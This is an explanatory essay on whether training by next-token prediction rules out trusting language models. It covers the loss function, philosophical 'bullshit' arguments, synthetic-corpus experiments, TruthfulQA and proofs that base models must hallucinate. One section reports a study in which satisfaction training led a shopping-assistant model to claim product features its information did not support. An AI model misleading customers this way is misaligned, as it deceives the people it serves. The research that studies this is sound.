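# Does training on next-token prediction mean a language model's assertions can never be trusted?

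## The argument and what "trustworthy" can mean

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on language models. People ask these chatbots about medicine, law, history and many other subjects, and they answer in fluent, confident prose, much of which is accurate and some of which is made up.

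One common explanation for why language models invent things is that training rewards them for predicting text well, whether or not the text is true. Many people conclude from this that nobody can ever trust what a language model asserts. Whether that follows depends on some details of the training and on what "trust" means, since the word covers several properties, and a source can have some without the others.

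### From tokens to assistants

Before a model can process a sentence, software splits it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, use the example "Mike Trout plays for the", which splits into five tokens. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. A series of layers then revises these lists. Each layer can add information from earlier tokens to a token's list, but not from later ones. The model uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. "Angels", the name of Trout's baseball team, should get a high probability.

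Developers set a language model's internal numbers, called weights, by pretraining the model to predict each next token in a large body of text. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* describes the procedure. The weights start as random numbers. The model predicts the next token of a text, and the training process nudges the weights towards the pattern that would have predicted it correctly. After trillions of tokens, the predictions are often good.

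The size of each nudge depends on a penalty, the cross-entropy loss. If *c* is the text so far and *x* is the token that came next in the document, then

loss = −ln p(*x* | *c*)

where p(*x* | *c*) is the probability that the model gave to *x* after seeing *c*. Training lowers the average of this penalty over the whole body of text.

Suppose the model gives "Angels" a probability of 0.6 and "Yankees" 0.1. If the document continues with "Angels", the penalty is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. If it continues with "Yankees", perhaps because its author was mistaken or was writing fiction, the penalty is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30, and the correction shifts probability towards "Yankees". The penalty depends only on the model's probabilities and the document's text, not on any facts about baseball.

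Now suppose that 95 of every 100 documents containing the phrase continue with "Angels" and the other 5 with "Yankees". A model that gives the two names probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 has an average penalty of 0.199. The penalty is 0.240 for probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.693 for an even split. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. This makes the loss a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting one's true probabilities gives the best expected score. However, these are probabilities of wording, and how well they serve as probabilities of fact depends on what people wrote.

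A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues documents, and it may well continue a question with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which covers all later training. They show the model examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they collect people's ratings of its answers and adjust the weights to make the kinds of answers people rate highly more probable. For problems with checkable solutions, such as sums or computer programs, they can reward correctness directly. Each of these stages has its own objective, and none of those objectives is to predict found text.

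### The argument in four steps

Written out in full, the case against ever trusting a language model has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Pretraining rewards likely text and not true text.
2. People can trust a system only for what its developers optimised it to do.
3. Nothing that developers add later changes this.
4. Therefore people can never trust what a language model asserts.

Few authors commit themselves to every line of the argument. The technology columnist Cringely comes closest. He writes that a language model optimises for the plausible and was "never, at any point, optimizing for true". In his account, a model that invents a court case, with a docket number and a holding, is doing what its makers built it to do, because the fake citation looks like the thousands of real ones in the training text. He thinks that language models have no view of the world and that no training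 will give them one. His remedy is to keep a checkable account of the world outside the model and let the model put into words only what that account supports. Cringely discloses that he co-founded a company built on this idea. The remedy weakens the conclusion that a language model's assertions can never be trusted, because people could trust what such a system asserts even though a next-token predictor would still write it.

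Hargadon (2026), in *Truth and AI*, makes a milder version of the argument. He writes that truth "enters only sideways", to the extent that true statements are also common, stable and consistent in the training data. He therefore grants that models are reliable on settled questions and sees the danger in contested ones, where the better-funded or more repetitive side gains influence whether or not it is right. He adds that a person who catches a company hiding a trial result will discount what it reports about its next drug. Training on frequency has no such mechanism, so a prolific liar gains influence with each repetition. He advises treating every output as a claim to examine, which is a much weaker conclusion than that a model's assertions can never be trusted.

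*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, is the academic precursor of these essays. It describes a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings together linguistic forms according to how they combined in its training data, without reference to meaning. Readers then supply the meaning themselves. Murray Shanahan, in a 2022 paper that Levinstein and Herrmann quote at length, compared the knowledge in a model to that in an encyclopaedia, which contains facts without knowing any. Shanahan limited the claim to the "bare-bones" model, which leaves open what to think of a larger system that contains one. Premise 3 settles that question without argument.

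### Indifference to truth

The best-known philosophical version of the argument is "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024), by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater of the University of Glasgow. Times Higher Education reported more than 400,000 reads soon after it appeared. The title uses a technical term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt's bullshitter cares only about the effect of the words, unlike a liar, who has to pay attention to the truth to hide it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. They call it "hard" if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about his or her aims, and "soft" otherwise.

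Their case for the soft kind is a dilemma. If ChatGPT has no intentions, then it has no intention to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, and it is designed to produce text that reads as if a human wrote it. Either way, it is indifferent to truth. They apply the label to true outputs as well as false ones because the same process generates both.

This thesis is about how a model produces its assertions, and it leaves open how often they are wrong. The Glasgow authors accept that true continuations may be likelier than false ones, so a model could beat chance while remaining indifferent to the truth. *Cut the Bullshit* (Flenady and Sparrow, 2025) defends the thesis and goes further in conceding that the outputs might match the facts "for the most part". Flenady and Sparrow distrust the outputs because a person who asserts something takes on a duty to back it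 up with reasons, and a machine can bear no such duty. This leaves a "testimony gap" where a responsible speaker should be. That is a serious worry about using chatbots as university tutors, which is their subject, but it does not depend on next-token prediction. It would apply equally to a machine with some other training objective, even one that had never made a mistake.

It is also unclear whether a mindless thing can be indifferent. Fisher (2024), in an article on the "bullshit potential" of language models, points out that stones on a beach that happen to form the word "hi" have not greeted anyone. She therefore defines "mindless bullshitting" by a missing procedure instead of an attitude, as issuing propositional content in response to a fact-seeking prompt without having assessed whether that content is true or false. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John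 Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond, an event she had no knowledge of. It described a summer's day in 1992, amused onlookers and a soaked but smiling Major. In November it answered the same prompt by saying that no record of such an incident existed. The change proves little about ChatGPT because, as Fisher acknowledges, other users could still elicit false accounts with similar prompts. But it illustrates how, under her definition, a model could stop bullshitting if its outputs were checked against outside sources.

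Under this definition, the sources need not be good and the answers need not be true. Fisher imagines a system that checks every statement and outputs only those it classifies as false. This system would not be bullshitting, but nobody should believe it. Proving that a system is indifferent to truth therefore does not prove that it is unreliable, or vice versa.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) instead locates the indifference in the reward, so that a system whose reward function doesn't depend on truth is already bullshitting, whatever goes on inside it. The charge of indifference then reduces to premise 1. But the charge no longer applies when developers change the reward, for example by rewarding only correct answers, so premise 3 needs evidence about what such rewards do.

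### What the objective leaves open

Premise 1 is true of pretraining, as the loss formula makes plain. The trouble lies in what people take it to imply. Compare two statements:

- The objective does not guarantee that the output is true.
- The objective guarantees that the output is not true.

"Training does not guarantee that outputs are true" and "training guarantees that outputs are not true" differ only in the position of the word "not", and premise 1 supports only the first, weaker statement. Hardly anyone believes that every output is false. The usual claim is that a model's outputs have no dependable connection with truth, but premise 1 doesn't support that either, because a connection can exist without being guaranteed. Finding out how close the connection is, and on which questions, requires measurement.

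Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, points out that after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and", the most probable next word is also the one that makes the sentence true. Routledge compares the model to a compass, whose needle responds only to the Earth's magnetic field but still helps travellers find geographic north. The comparison also supports caution, because a compass deviates from true north by an amount that varies from place to place, and it is useless near the magnetic pole. Navigators can correct for the deviation because they have charts of it.

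Compasses and human eyesight both cast doubt on premise 2. Natural selection rewarded survival and reproduction rather than truth, yet people trust their eyes. Levinstein and Herrmann cite the philosopher W. V. Quine's remark that creatures that keep drawing wrong conclusions from experience tend to die before they reproduce. One may object that eyesight has earned trust through its long record of success. In that case the record justifies the trust, whatever the origin of eyes, and a language model can acquire a record too.

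Routledge's longer journal article, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), draws on several philosophical accounts of function to examine the related question of what a language model is for. The loss used to train a model can differ from the job people build and use it for. A weaker form of premise 2 still holds: an objective that leaves out truth gives no reason for trust, so any such reason must come from somewhere else.

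### Does tracking the truth answer the charge?

According to Levinstein and Herrmann, Shanahan and Bender's group both infer that because a model only predicts tokens, nothing inside it can be sensitive to truth. Their main reply compares the model to an investor who cares only about her returns. She still has beliefs about the firms she invests in. Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, represents what she believes with a probability function and what she wants with a utility function. Truth isn't part of her utility function, but she needs accurate probabilities to earn good returns. Similarly, telling true from false might help a model predict the next token.

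A shop receipt shows how this could work. It lists two items, priced at 17.40 and 22.85, and then the word "total". A model that can add will put most of its probability on 40.25 and receive a small penalty, while one that has only memorised old receipts will do badly on new ones. Training a model to predict the next token here therefore also pushes it to get the sum right.

Levinstein and Herrmann claim only that this is a live hypothesis. They note that in some settings accurate beliefs bring no advantage, and in others an agent does better without forming beliefs at all. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. Their own experiments gave discouraging results for the existing methods of finding such beliefs inside a network.

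Even if the hypothesis is correct, it answers only part of the charge of indifference. The investor will talk up a share he knows is worthless if that pays. Similarly, a base model continuing a post from a flat-earth forum lowers its loss by writing what flat-earthers write, even if its internal activations clearly mark the claim as false. The reply therefore rebuts the claim that a predictor *cannot* track truth, but it doesn't show that anything connects what the model tracks to what it asserts, which is the connection the Glasgow authors find missing.

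Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure indifference to truth. For a set of statements, they recorded the probability a model placed on each being true, which they treated as its belief, and whether the model then claimed it was true. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between belief and claim. A score near 1 means that claims are almost uncorrelated with beliefs. A score near 0 means that they are strongly correlated, either positively, as in a sincere speaker (*r* near +1), or negatively, as in a systematic liar (*r* near −1). An honest mistake, in which the model asserts a falsehood it represents as true, does not count as indifference.

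They then compared small Llama models from Meta before and after further training on user satisfaction. The models played a shopping assistant with private information about a product. In cases where this information left open whether the product had the feature the customer wanted, one model's rate of claiming that it did rose from 20.9% to 84.5% after the training. In cases where the information ruled the feature out, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The index rose by 0.285. The researchers interpreted this as the model becoming less committed to reporting the facts, rather than much more confused about them.

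The measure of belief is rough, since it comes from the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions, and rewarding a small model for pleasing shoppers is an easy way to make it behave badly. But the result implies that indifference is a matter of degree and that post-training changes it. Defenders of premise 3 may welcome the direction of the change, but the fact that training can change indifference at all is harder for them to accept, because if one reward weakens the link between what a model believes and what it claims, another might strengthen it.

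### Five things that trust can rest on

The conclusion that people can *never trust* what a model asserts is still ambiguous, because a person who trusts a source may be relying on any of five properties.

In the most demanding sense of the word, a trustworthy source asserts nothing false. People who say a model can "never" be trusted often have this standard in mind, although no textbook or physician meets it. A program could meet it by abstaining on every question, which means answering "I don't know" or otherwise declining to assert anything, but it would be useless. For base models that do answer, a theorem puts a lower bound on the errors.

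Everyday trust usually rests on a known error rate for a stated kind of question. Medical tests, for example, come with such rates. A rate measured on one kind of question gives little assurance about another. A model that gets one question in a hundred wrong about capital cities might get half of them wrong about the birthdays of minor chemists.

Calibrated confidence helps a reader judge a single answer, whereas an error rate describes a whole batch. A source is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A calibrated source can still be wrong most of the time. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the sentence "I went out with my friend Mr. ____", where the best available guess is a common surname such as "Smith". Suppose the model correctly gives "Smith" a probability of 1%. If the software then happens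 to pick "Smith", the printed sentence doesn't show that the name has a 99% chance of being wrong.

That is one route to a hallucination, a plausible false statement made as if it were known. "Hallucination" is the standard term, though Hicks, Humphries and Slater reject it because it suggests a fault in perception, and the blog post uses "shameless guesses" instead. Calibration offers a way to reduce hallucinations. If a calibrated model answers only when its confidence is at least 90%, no more than about one answer in ten should be wrong.

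A model can be honest without being accurate. It is honest if it asserts only what it represents as true, but those representations can be wrong. This definition applies only if the model represents some things as true. Researchers look for such representations with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations.

Finally, an assertion can come with support that a reader or another program can verify, such as a quoted passage, a calculation or a formal proof. Trust then rests on the check. The validity of a proof doesn't depend on who wrote it, or on the training objective of the model that wrote it. Premise 2 is therefore irrelevant here, provided that somebody carries out the check.

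An argument that rules out one of these properties may leave the other four untouched. Nine lines of theory and experiment bear on the premises and the conclusion:

| Case | Point at issue | Kind of trust |
|---|---|---|
| A training corpus with a right and a wrong answer to every problem | Premise 1: can a reward for likely text still favour true answers? | Known error rate |
| The birthday theorem | Conclusion: must a well-trained base model make errors? | Freedom from error |
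| Compounding errors and uncomputable answers | Conclusion: does "never" hold for every possible model? | Freedom from error |
| Confidence before and after post-training | Premises 2 and 3: does prediction yield usable confidence, and does it last? | Calibrated confidence |
| Truth inside the network | Premise 2: do predictors come to represent truth anyway? | Honesty |
| Exams and rewards that penalise guessing | Premise 3: can new incentives produce abstention? | Known error rate, calibrated confidence |
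| Confessions | Premise 3: can training make a model report its own failings? | Honesty |
| Retrieval of documents | Premise 3: do sources at hand repair the answers? | Checkable support |
| Checked proofs and statistical filters | Premise 2: must trust rest on the model at all? | Checkable support, known error rate |

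## A training corpus in which every problem has a right and a wrong answer

A model trained on shop receipts predicts them better if it adds correctly, because nearly all the printed totals are right. Text that contradicts itself is a harder test. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models from scratch on such text and measured how much probability they gave to the right answers.

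### Two kinds of error

A program generated 5,000 mathematics problems in multi-step arithmetic, factoring, solving equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. The two solutions had the same format, and no label showed which was correct.

Krestnikov built separate corpora for two kinds of error. For example, the correct answer when simplifying 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x* is 2*x* + 15. In the random-error corpus, the program replaced a step with a plausible slip, giving an answer such as 2*x* + 11, and the slips followed no pattern across problems. In the other corpus, the program applied a single false rule to every problem of the same type. For expanding brackets the rule was *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*, which changes the answer to 2*x* + 5. A pupil who had misunderstood brackets would make the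 same mistake every time. Krestnikov calls these errors coherent, meaning consistent with one another.

To score a model, he took the probability it gave to the correct solution and divided it by the total for the correct solution and every wrong one:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(false₁) + … + P(falseₙ))

The sum includes every false solution that the program could have written for that problem. When the errors were random, each problem had 12 possible false solutions on average, only one of which was in the training text.

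A model that copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. The text contains each problem once with the right solution and once with a wrong one, so the model would give half its probability to each. If it has not memorized which error appeared, it may spread the second half over all 12 candidate errors, but their probabilities still add up to half. A score above 50% means that the model gives correct solutions more probability than their frequency in the text.

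The cross-entropy loss on this corpus is also lowest at 50%, for the same reason that it was lowest when the probabilities for "Angels" and "Yankees" matched the documents. So the objective itself doesn't reward favouring the truth here. If a model does favour it, the cause must be how a network of limited size learns from the text.

### Why pairwise tests overstate the effect

Researchers have usually tested for a preference by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer and counting how often the correct one gets more probability. Suppose a corpus gives the right answer to 7 × 8 half the time and otherwise gives one of ten wrong numbers, each equally often. A model that copies these frequencies gives 56 a probability of 0.5 and each wrong number 0.05. The right answer is then ten times as probable as any wrong one, so the model scores 100%, although it has only reproduced the frequencies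 in the corpus. Krestnikov's share for the same model is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), which is 50%.

The two measures gave very different results for his models. The table lists model sizes in parameters, or weights, and each result is an average over four training runs.

| Model size | Random errors: pairwise score | Random errors: correct share | Consistent errors: correct share | Consistent errors: share where lengths match |
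|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

With random errors, the largest model gave the correct solutions 59.0%, nine points more than copying would. The same model's pairwise score was 37 points above chance, about four times that margin. On a second corpus, made with a different generator, a model of this size gave the correct solutions 59.4%.

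The three smaller models showed no preference for the truth on the main corpus, but their low scores do not show a preference for error. Krestnikov also trained models on a related corpus with no false solutions, where a perfect score would be 100%. The 86-million-parameter model scored 99.7%, but the 3.5-million-parameter model scored only 64.1% because it spread probability over wrong answers it had never read. Poor arithmetic therefore lowers the score and could hide a small preference for the truth. On the second corpus, where no problem had both right and wrong solutions, models with 12 million or more parameters preferred the truth.

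No model favoured the correct solutions when the false ones followed a consistent rule. The scores, 43.5% to 48.8%, were probably below 50% because the false solutions were on average about half a character shorter. A model computes the probability of a string by multiplying the probabilities of its characters, so shorter strings tend to get higher probabilities. Where the correct and false solutions were the same length, the scores were close to 50%.

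The result was the same with ordinary prose. Krestnikov took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and, in half of the training text, swapped names according to one fixed scheme, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models gave the true paragraph a higher probability in 46% to 49% of comparisons. The pairwise test is fair here because each true paragraph has only one false counterpart.

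### Outnumbered truths

Real text does not contain right and wrong answers in equal numbers. When Krestnikov gave each problem one correct solution and two with random errors, copying the training frequencies would have given correct solutions a 33.3% share, and the 86-million-parameter model gave them 44.9%. With four erroneous solutions per problem, copying would have given 20% and the model gave 36.1%, so its advantage over copying did not shrink as errors became more common.

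Consistent errors, by contrast, had more influence when they were more common. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the smallest model favoured it in 72% of comparisons, and when it supplied 80%, in 90%. Hargadon worries about claims gaining influence through repetition in this way, and nothing in the training counteracted it.

Which answer the software prints also matters to users. In the 7 × 8 example, the model has no preference for truth, but software that always picks the most probable answer will print 56 every time, because the wrong answers differ from one another and split their share of the probability. This same scattering makes the pairwise test unreliable as a measure of preference. When Krestnikov had his 86-million-parameter models solve new problems this way, the one trained with random errors got 52.8% right and the one trained with errors that followed a consistent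 rule got 35.5%, although half of the solutions in each corpus were correct.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found a related effect in chess. They trained a model to predict moves in transcripts of human games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They proved that low-temperature sampling, which chooses the most probable moves more often, can enable this. An imitator can therefore be more reliable than the people it imitates, as long as those people make different mistakes.

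### The compression explanation and its withdrawal

Krestnikov began with a theory of why training might favour correct answers. Lowering the cross-entropy loss amounts to compressing the text, since a good predictor needs fewer bits to record what comes next. One rule of algebra covers thousands of correct solutions, but a model has to memorise random errors one by one. If training favours whatever compresses best, it should favour the truth over random errors and be neutral between the truth and an equally simple false rule. It should also penalise more complicated false systems more heavily.

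He tested the last prediction twice, and it failed both times. First he increased the number of false rules and chose one at random for each problem. Going from one false rule to two raised the pairwise score from 47% to 79%, an increase that was the main evidence in an earlier version of the paper. But the share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, because the second false rule split the wrong answers into two groups without making them less probable in total.

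In the other test, Krestnikov used a single false rule for multiplication that added an amount from a fixed table to the product, and he lengthened the table from 1 entry to 64. At 86 million parameters, preference for the correct answer over the one false answer in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the table grew. When the correct answer was compared with all the false answers the table could produce, the preference fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that the preference grows with the complexity of the false system. He keeps compression as the motivation for the experiments but no longer presents it as a mechanism they measured.

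The one-entry table was an exception to the main result. Its single false rule consistently adds the same amount to the first product in every problem, yet the correct answer scored above 50% at every model size. Unlike the false rules in the main corpora, this one left the rest of the working correct, but Krestnikov has no measured explanation for the difference. A false rule's consistency therefore does not by itself determine whether a model favors the correct answer.

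### Errors that the model can predict

Another experiment varied how well a model could predict which wrong answer would appear. The models were larger, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and Krestnikov tested them on problems outside the training text. He scored every version against the same list of about 17 wrong answers per problem, except the version with a single consistent rule.

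When the program picked the wrong answer at random, the correct answer's share was between 54.5% and 56.8%. In another version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared. The models could learn this pattern, and the share fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%. When the choice depended on two or three digits, which was harder to learn, the share was just under 50%. The single consistent rule again gave about 50%. Models trained without errors scored above 96%, so generally poor arithmetic does not explain the differences.

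The models still gave the correct answer more probability than the particular wrong answer that the pattern picked out, which suggests that they had not come to favour the false system. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer had 65.1% of the two answers' combined probability. The low overall share could mean that the models had moved towards the false system, or that learning the pattern had made them less confident in the correct arithmetic. Krestnikov cannot tell which, because he saved only the ratios of the probabilities and deleted the weights. The two main versions also used different sets of problems.

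### Misconceptions copied from the web

Shared misconceptions are the counterpart, in natural text, of a consistent false rule. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions on health, law, conspiracy theories and other subjects that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The paper distinguishes two reasons why a model gives a false answer. One is that the model has not learned something well enough. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 had not learned multiplication well enough to compute 1241 × 123, and replied 14812, roughly a tenth of the true product. The other is that the false answer is probable in the training text. The paper calls such an answer an "imitative falsehood", and better learning should make it more common.

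The best model, the largest version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, avoided falsehood on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. "No comment" counted as truthful, and only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, against 87% of the person's. Lin and colleagues had discarded many questions that GPT-3 reliably answered correctly, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary questions.

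Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a true but unhelpful answer about glass and reflections, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. To test whether odd phrasing caused the errors, the researchers turned each question into plain trivia by changing one to three words. The larger models did better on these versions, which supports the view that they had learned the misconceptions as well as the facts.

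The trend did not last. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, an update the benchmark's creators published in January 2025, reported that even base models now seemed to improve with size. In the new version, models choose between one true and one false answer. The creators judged that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance, though they had no human score for this format. Base models still did substantially worse than chat models of similar general ability. The creators took this gap as a sign that post-training makes models more truthful, which is early evidence against premise 3.

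The format of the test affects these comparisons. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the older multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators wrote the two-choice version in response, and found that models' scores on the two versions agreed closely. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reported about 67% accuracy for two older chat models, DeepSeek-v3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it used its own scoring system, so this figure cannot be compared directly with the 58% from 2021.

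### What remains of premise 1

Premise 1 correctly describes the loss. Krestnikov concludes that within his settings the objective contains no inherent "truth compass", and the TruthfulQA results from 2021 fit that conclusion. But a model can still be right more often than its sources, because correct answers have an advantage when errors are scattered. A reader therefore has more reason to worry about a mistake that many authors share, or that someone has planted in many documents, than about one author's slip. Removing every falsehood from the training text would not prevent all errors, since some arise even from flawless data.

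We don't know how large the advantage is in commercial models, and Krestnikov makes no claim about them. His largest models had 3.08 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, and trained on less than one full pass through their text. The design of the network may matter too. With random errors, a 413-million-parameter model built like the older GPT-2 scored 51.2%, while a model of almost the same size with a newer design scored 56.8%.

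Mathematics is also a favourable subject because a model can work out the right answer from the problem, whereas it cannot calculate the date of a battle. On the other hand, real text contains clues that Krestnikov deliberately removed, such as differences in style and the tendency of true statements to appear together. His synthetic errors cannot show how much those clues help, or how often people write down different mistakes rather than the same one.

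## Birthdays: why a well-trained base model must make some errors

A base model will make some things up even if every statement in its training text is true, because some facts follow no pattern. Birthdays are the standard example. A person's name and career don't reveal the date, so a model that has not read it can only guess or abstain. The strongest mathematical result on the sceptic's side builds on this observation. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) prove that any model that fits its training text well has a minimum error rate.

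The original theorem covered models that produce statements without being asked anything. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended it to models that answer questions and can abstain. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

### Predicting lunch and reporting lunch

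Kalai and Vempala begin with an invented sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful. But a program that wrote such sentences itself would nearly always write falsehoods, because far more of these sentences are plausible than true.

The internet contains many reports of what people ate for lunch, and a model with a low cross-entropy loss will produce such reports about as often as people do. It can repeat the reports in its training data, but when it produces new ones, it can't distinguish true reports from other plausible ones.

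### From writing to judging

Kalai and colleagues relate writing true statements to recognising them, using a test they call "Is-It-Valid". Half of the test items are true statements, drawn with the same frequencies as in the training text. The other half are plausible false statements picked at random. We can use any language model to classify these items by labelling a statement "valid" if the model gives it a probability higher than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements.

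The theorem relates the model's mistakes on this test to the falsehoods it writes:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a statement the model generates is false, and the misclassification rate is the share of test items it judges wrongly. The ratio of valid to false statements, |V|/|E|, is small for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

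Suppose first that the model accepts a false statement. That statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|. Each mistake of this kind therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's generation error as to its test error.

Suppose the model rejects some true statements, and that these make up 30% of the training distribution and so 15% of the test. If δ is zero, the model also puts 30% of its output on statements below the threshold. True statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, which is small, because there are few of them and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the 30% must be false, and 30% is twice the 15% that the model got wrong on the test. Adding the two kinds of mistake gives the bound.

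### Why training keeps the miscalibration term small

A model with a large δ could escape the bound, but pretraining pushes δ towards zero. For example, statements above the threshold might make up 70% of the training distribution while the model gives them a total probability of 80%. Multiplying the model's probability for each of these statements by 0.58, then rescaling all its probabilities to add up to 1, would lower that total to about 70% and reduce the average cross-entropy loss by about 0.028.

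Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss at the start of such a rescaling. If δ is not zero, a small rescaling in one direction would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. The argument assumes that the network is flexible enough to make this simple adjustment. They also cite experiments in which base models were calibrated in related senses.

A small δ is a weak requirement. A model that gave every plausible statement the same probability would have a δ of zero, even though its probabilities wouldn't distinguish true statements from false ones.

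Calibration here means that the model produces statements about as often as the training text does. This differs from the calibrated confidence that helps a reader judge an answer. An assistant that says "I don't know" about every obscure birthday is badly calibrated in the first sense, because documents do state obscure birthdays, but its stated confidence could still match how often it is right. This explains why Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated".

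### Counting the birthdays the model has not read

To calculate the bound, we need the misclassification rate for birthdays. Kalai and colleagues assume that each person's birthday is an independent random draw from the possible dates. The training data consist of *N* examples, each pairing a question about someone's birthday with either the correct date or an abstention.

The proof then uses a "key trick". Training cannot depend on dates that are missing from the training data, so we can treat those dates as if they were picked at random after training. Suppose the model has to judge whether dates are correct for a person it has not read about, and it accepts a quarter of the 365 possible dates. The true date has a three-in-four chance of being rejected, and a random false date has a one-in-four chance of being accepted. True and false items are equally common on the test, so the model gets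 half of them wrong on average. The error rate is the same whatever fraction of the dates the model accepts.

For people missing from the training data, the misclassification rate is one half, and the lower bound on the error rate is twice that, or one. The model's overall error rate must therefore be at least roughly the proportion of new examples that state the birthday of someone whose birthday was not in the training data.

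Nobody can directly count the facts missing from a training set, but a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing estimates how often they will come up. A training set might have ten examples, with five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, one about a baker and one about a schoolteacher. If one example is removed at random, there is a two in ten chance that none of the other nine is about the same person, because only the baker and the schoolteacher appear once. The share of examples about people who appear only once therefore estimates how often the next example will be about someone new.

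This share is the singleton rate. Ten examples give only a crude estimate, but its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*N*. Putting the pieces together, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know".

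Suppose there are 100 million examples and 20% of them are singletons. With 364 wrong dates, 2/|E| is 0.0055. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.42, so the next term is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 0.0146. The result is

0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ ≈ 0.18 − δ

A well-calibrated base model would therefore give a false birthday in at least about 18% of its responses. With 1 million examples, the guaranteed minimum drops to 7.7%. With 10,000, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees no minimum. The 20% is illustrative and wasn't measured from any real training text.

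The bound is also close to the best possible. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a simple learning method, with δ equal to zero, that memorises every birthday in the training data. For anyone else, it abstains as often as the documents do and otherwise picks a date at random. In the same example, its error rate is at most about 20.1%.

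This learner sometimes abstains, but it still makes errors. Putting "I don't know" into the training text doesn't teach a model to say so when it doesn't know, because those examples reflect what the writers didn't know. A model that imitates them learns how often people abstain.

The 18% is an average over questions that occur with the same frequencies as in the training data, where celebrities come up often. The same model's error rate should be much higher for someone who asks only about people in local obituaries, and much lower for someone who asks only about film stars.

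### Which facts the bound covers

Kalai and Vempala assume that the training data contain no errors because they wanted to show that errors arise even under ideal conditions. This assumption makes their result stronger. Real training text contains mistakes that a model may copy, so its error rate is likely to be higher.

The restriction to arbitrary facts matters more. Kalai and Vempala contrast arbitrary facts with systematic ones, such as 572 < 120523, which a model can work out from a rule even if it has never read them. They find no statistical reason for a model to err on systematic facts. The same holds for arbitrary facts that the training text repeats. Country capitals, for example, appear so often that their singleton rate is essentially zero, so the bound permits an error rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely get capitals wrong.

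The theorem therefore doesn't explain some well-known errors. Language models have often invented references to books and articles, even though authors, publishers and indexes usually list a real publication in several places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may not have enough capacity to store all the real titles, because its weights also have to encode many other kinds of information. A plain database of titles drawn from the same training text would be more reliable.

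Better models can remove errors such as miscounting letters, but no improvement in the network will reveal a birthday that the training text left out. Kalai and colleagues asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The right answer, 1, requires no knowledge of the world, but the model receives the word as a few tokens rather than as letters, which makes counting harder. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right.

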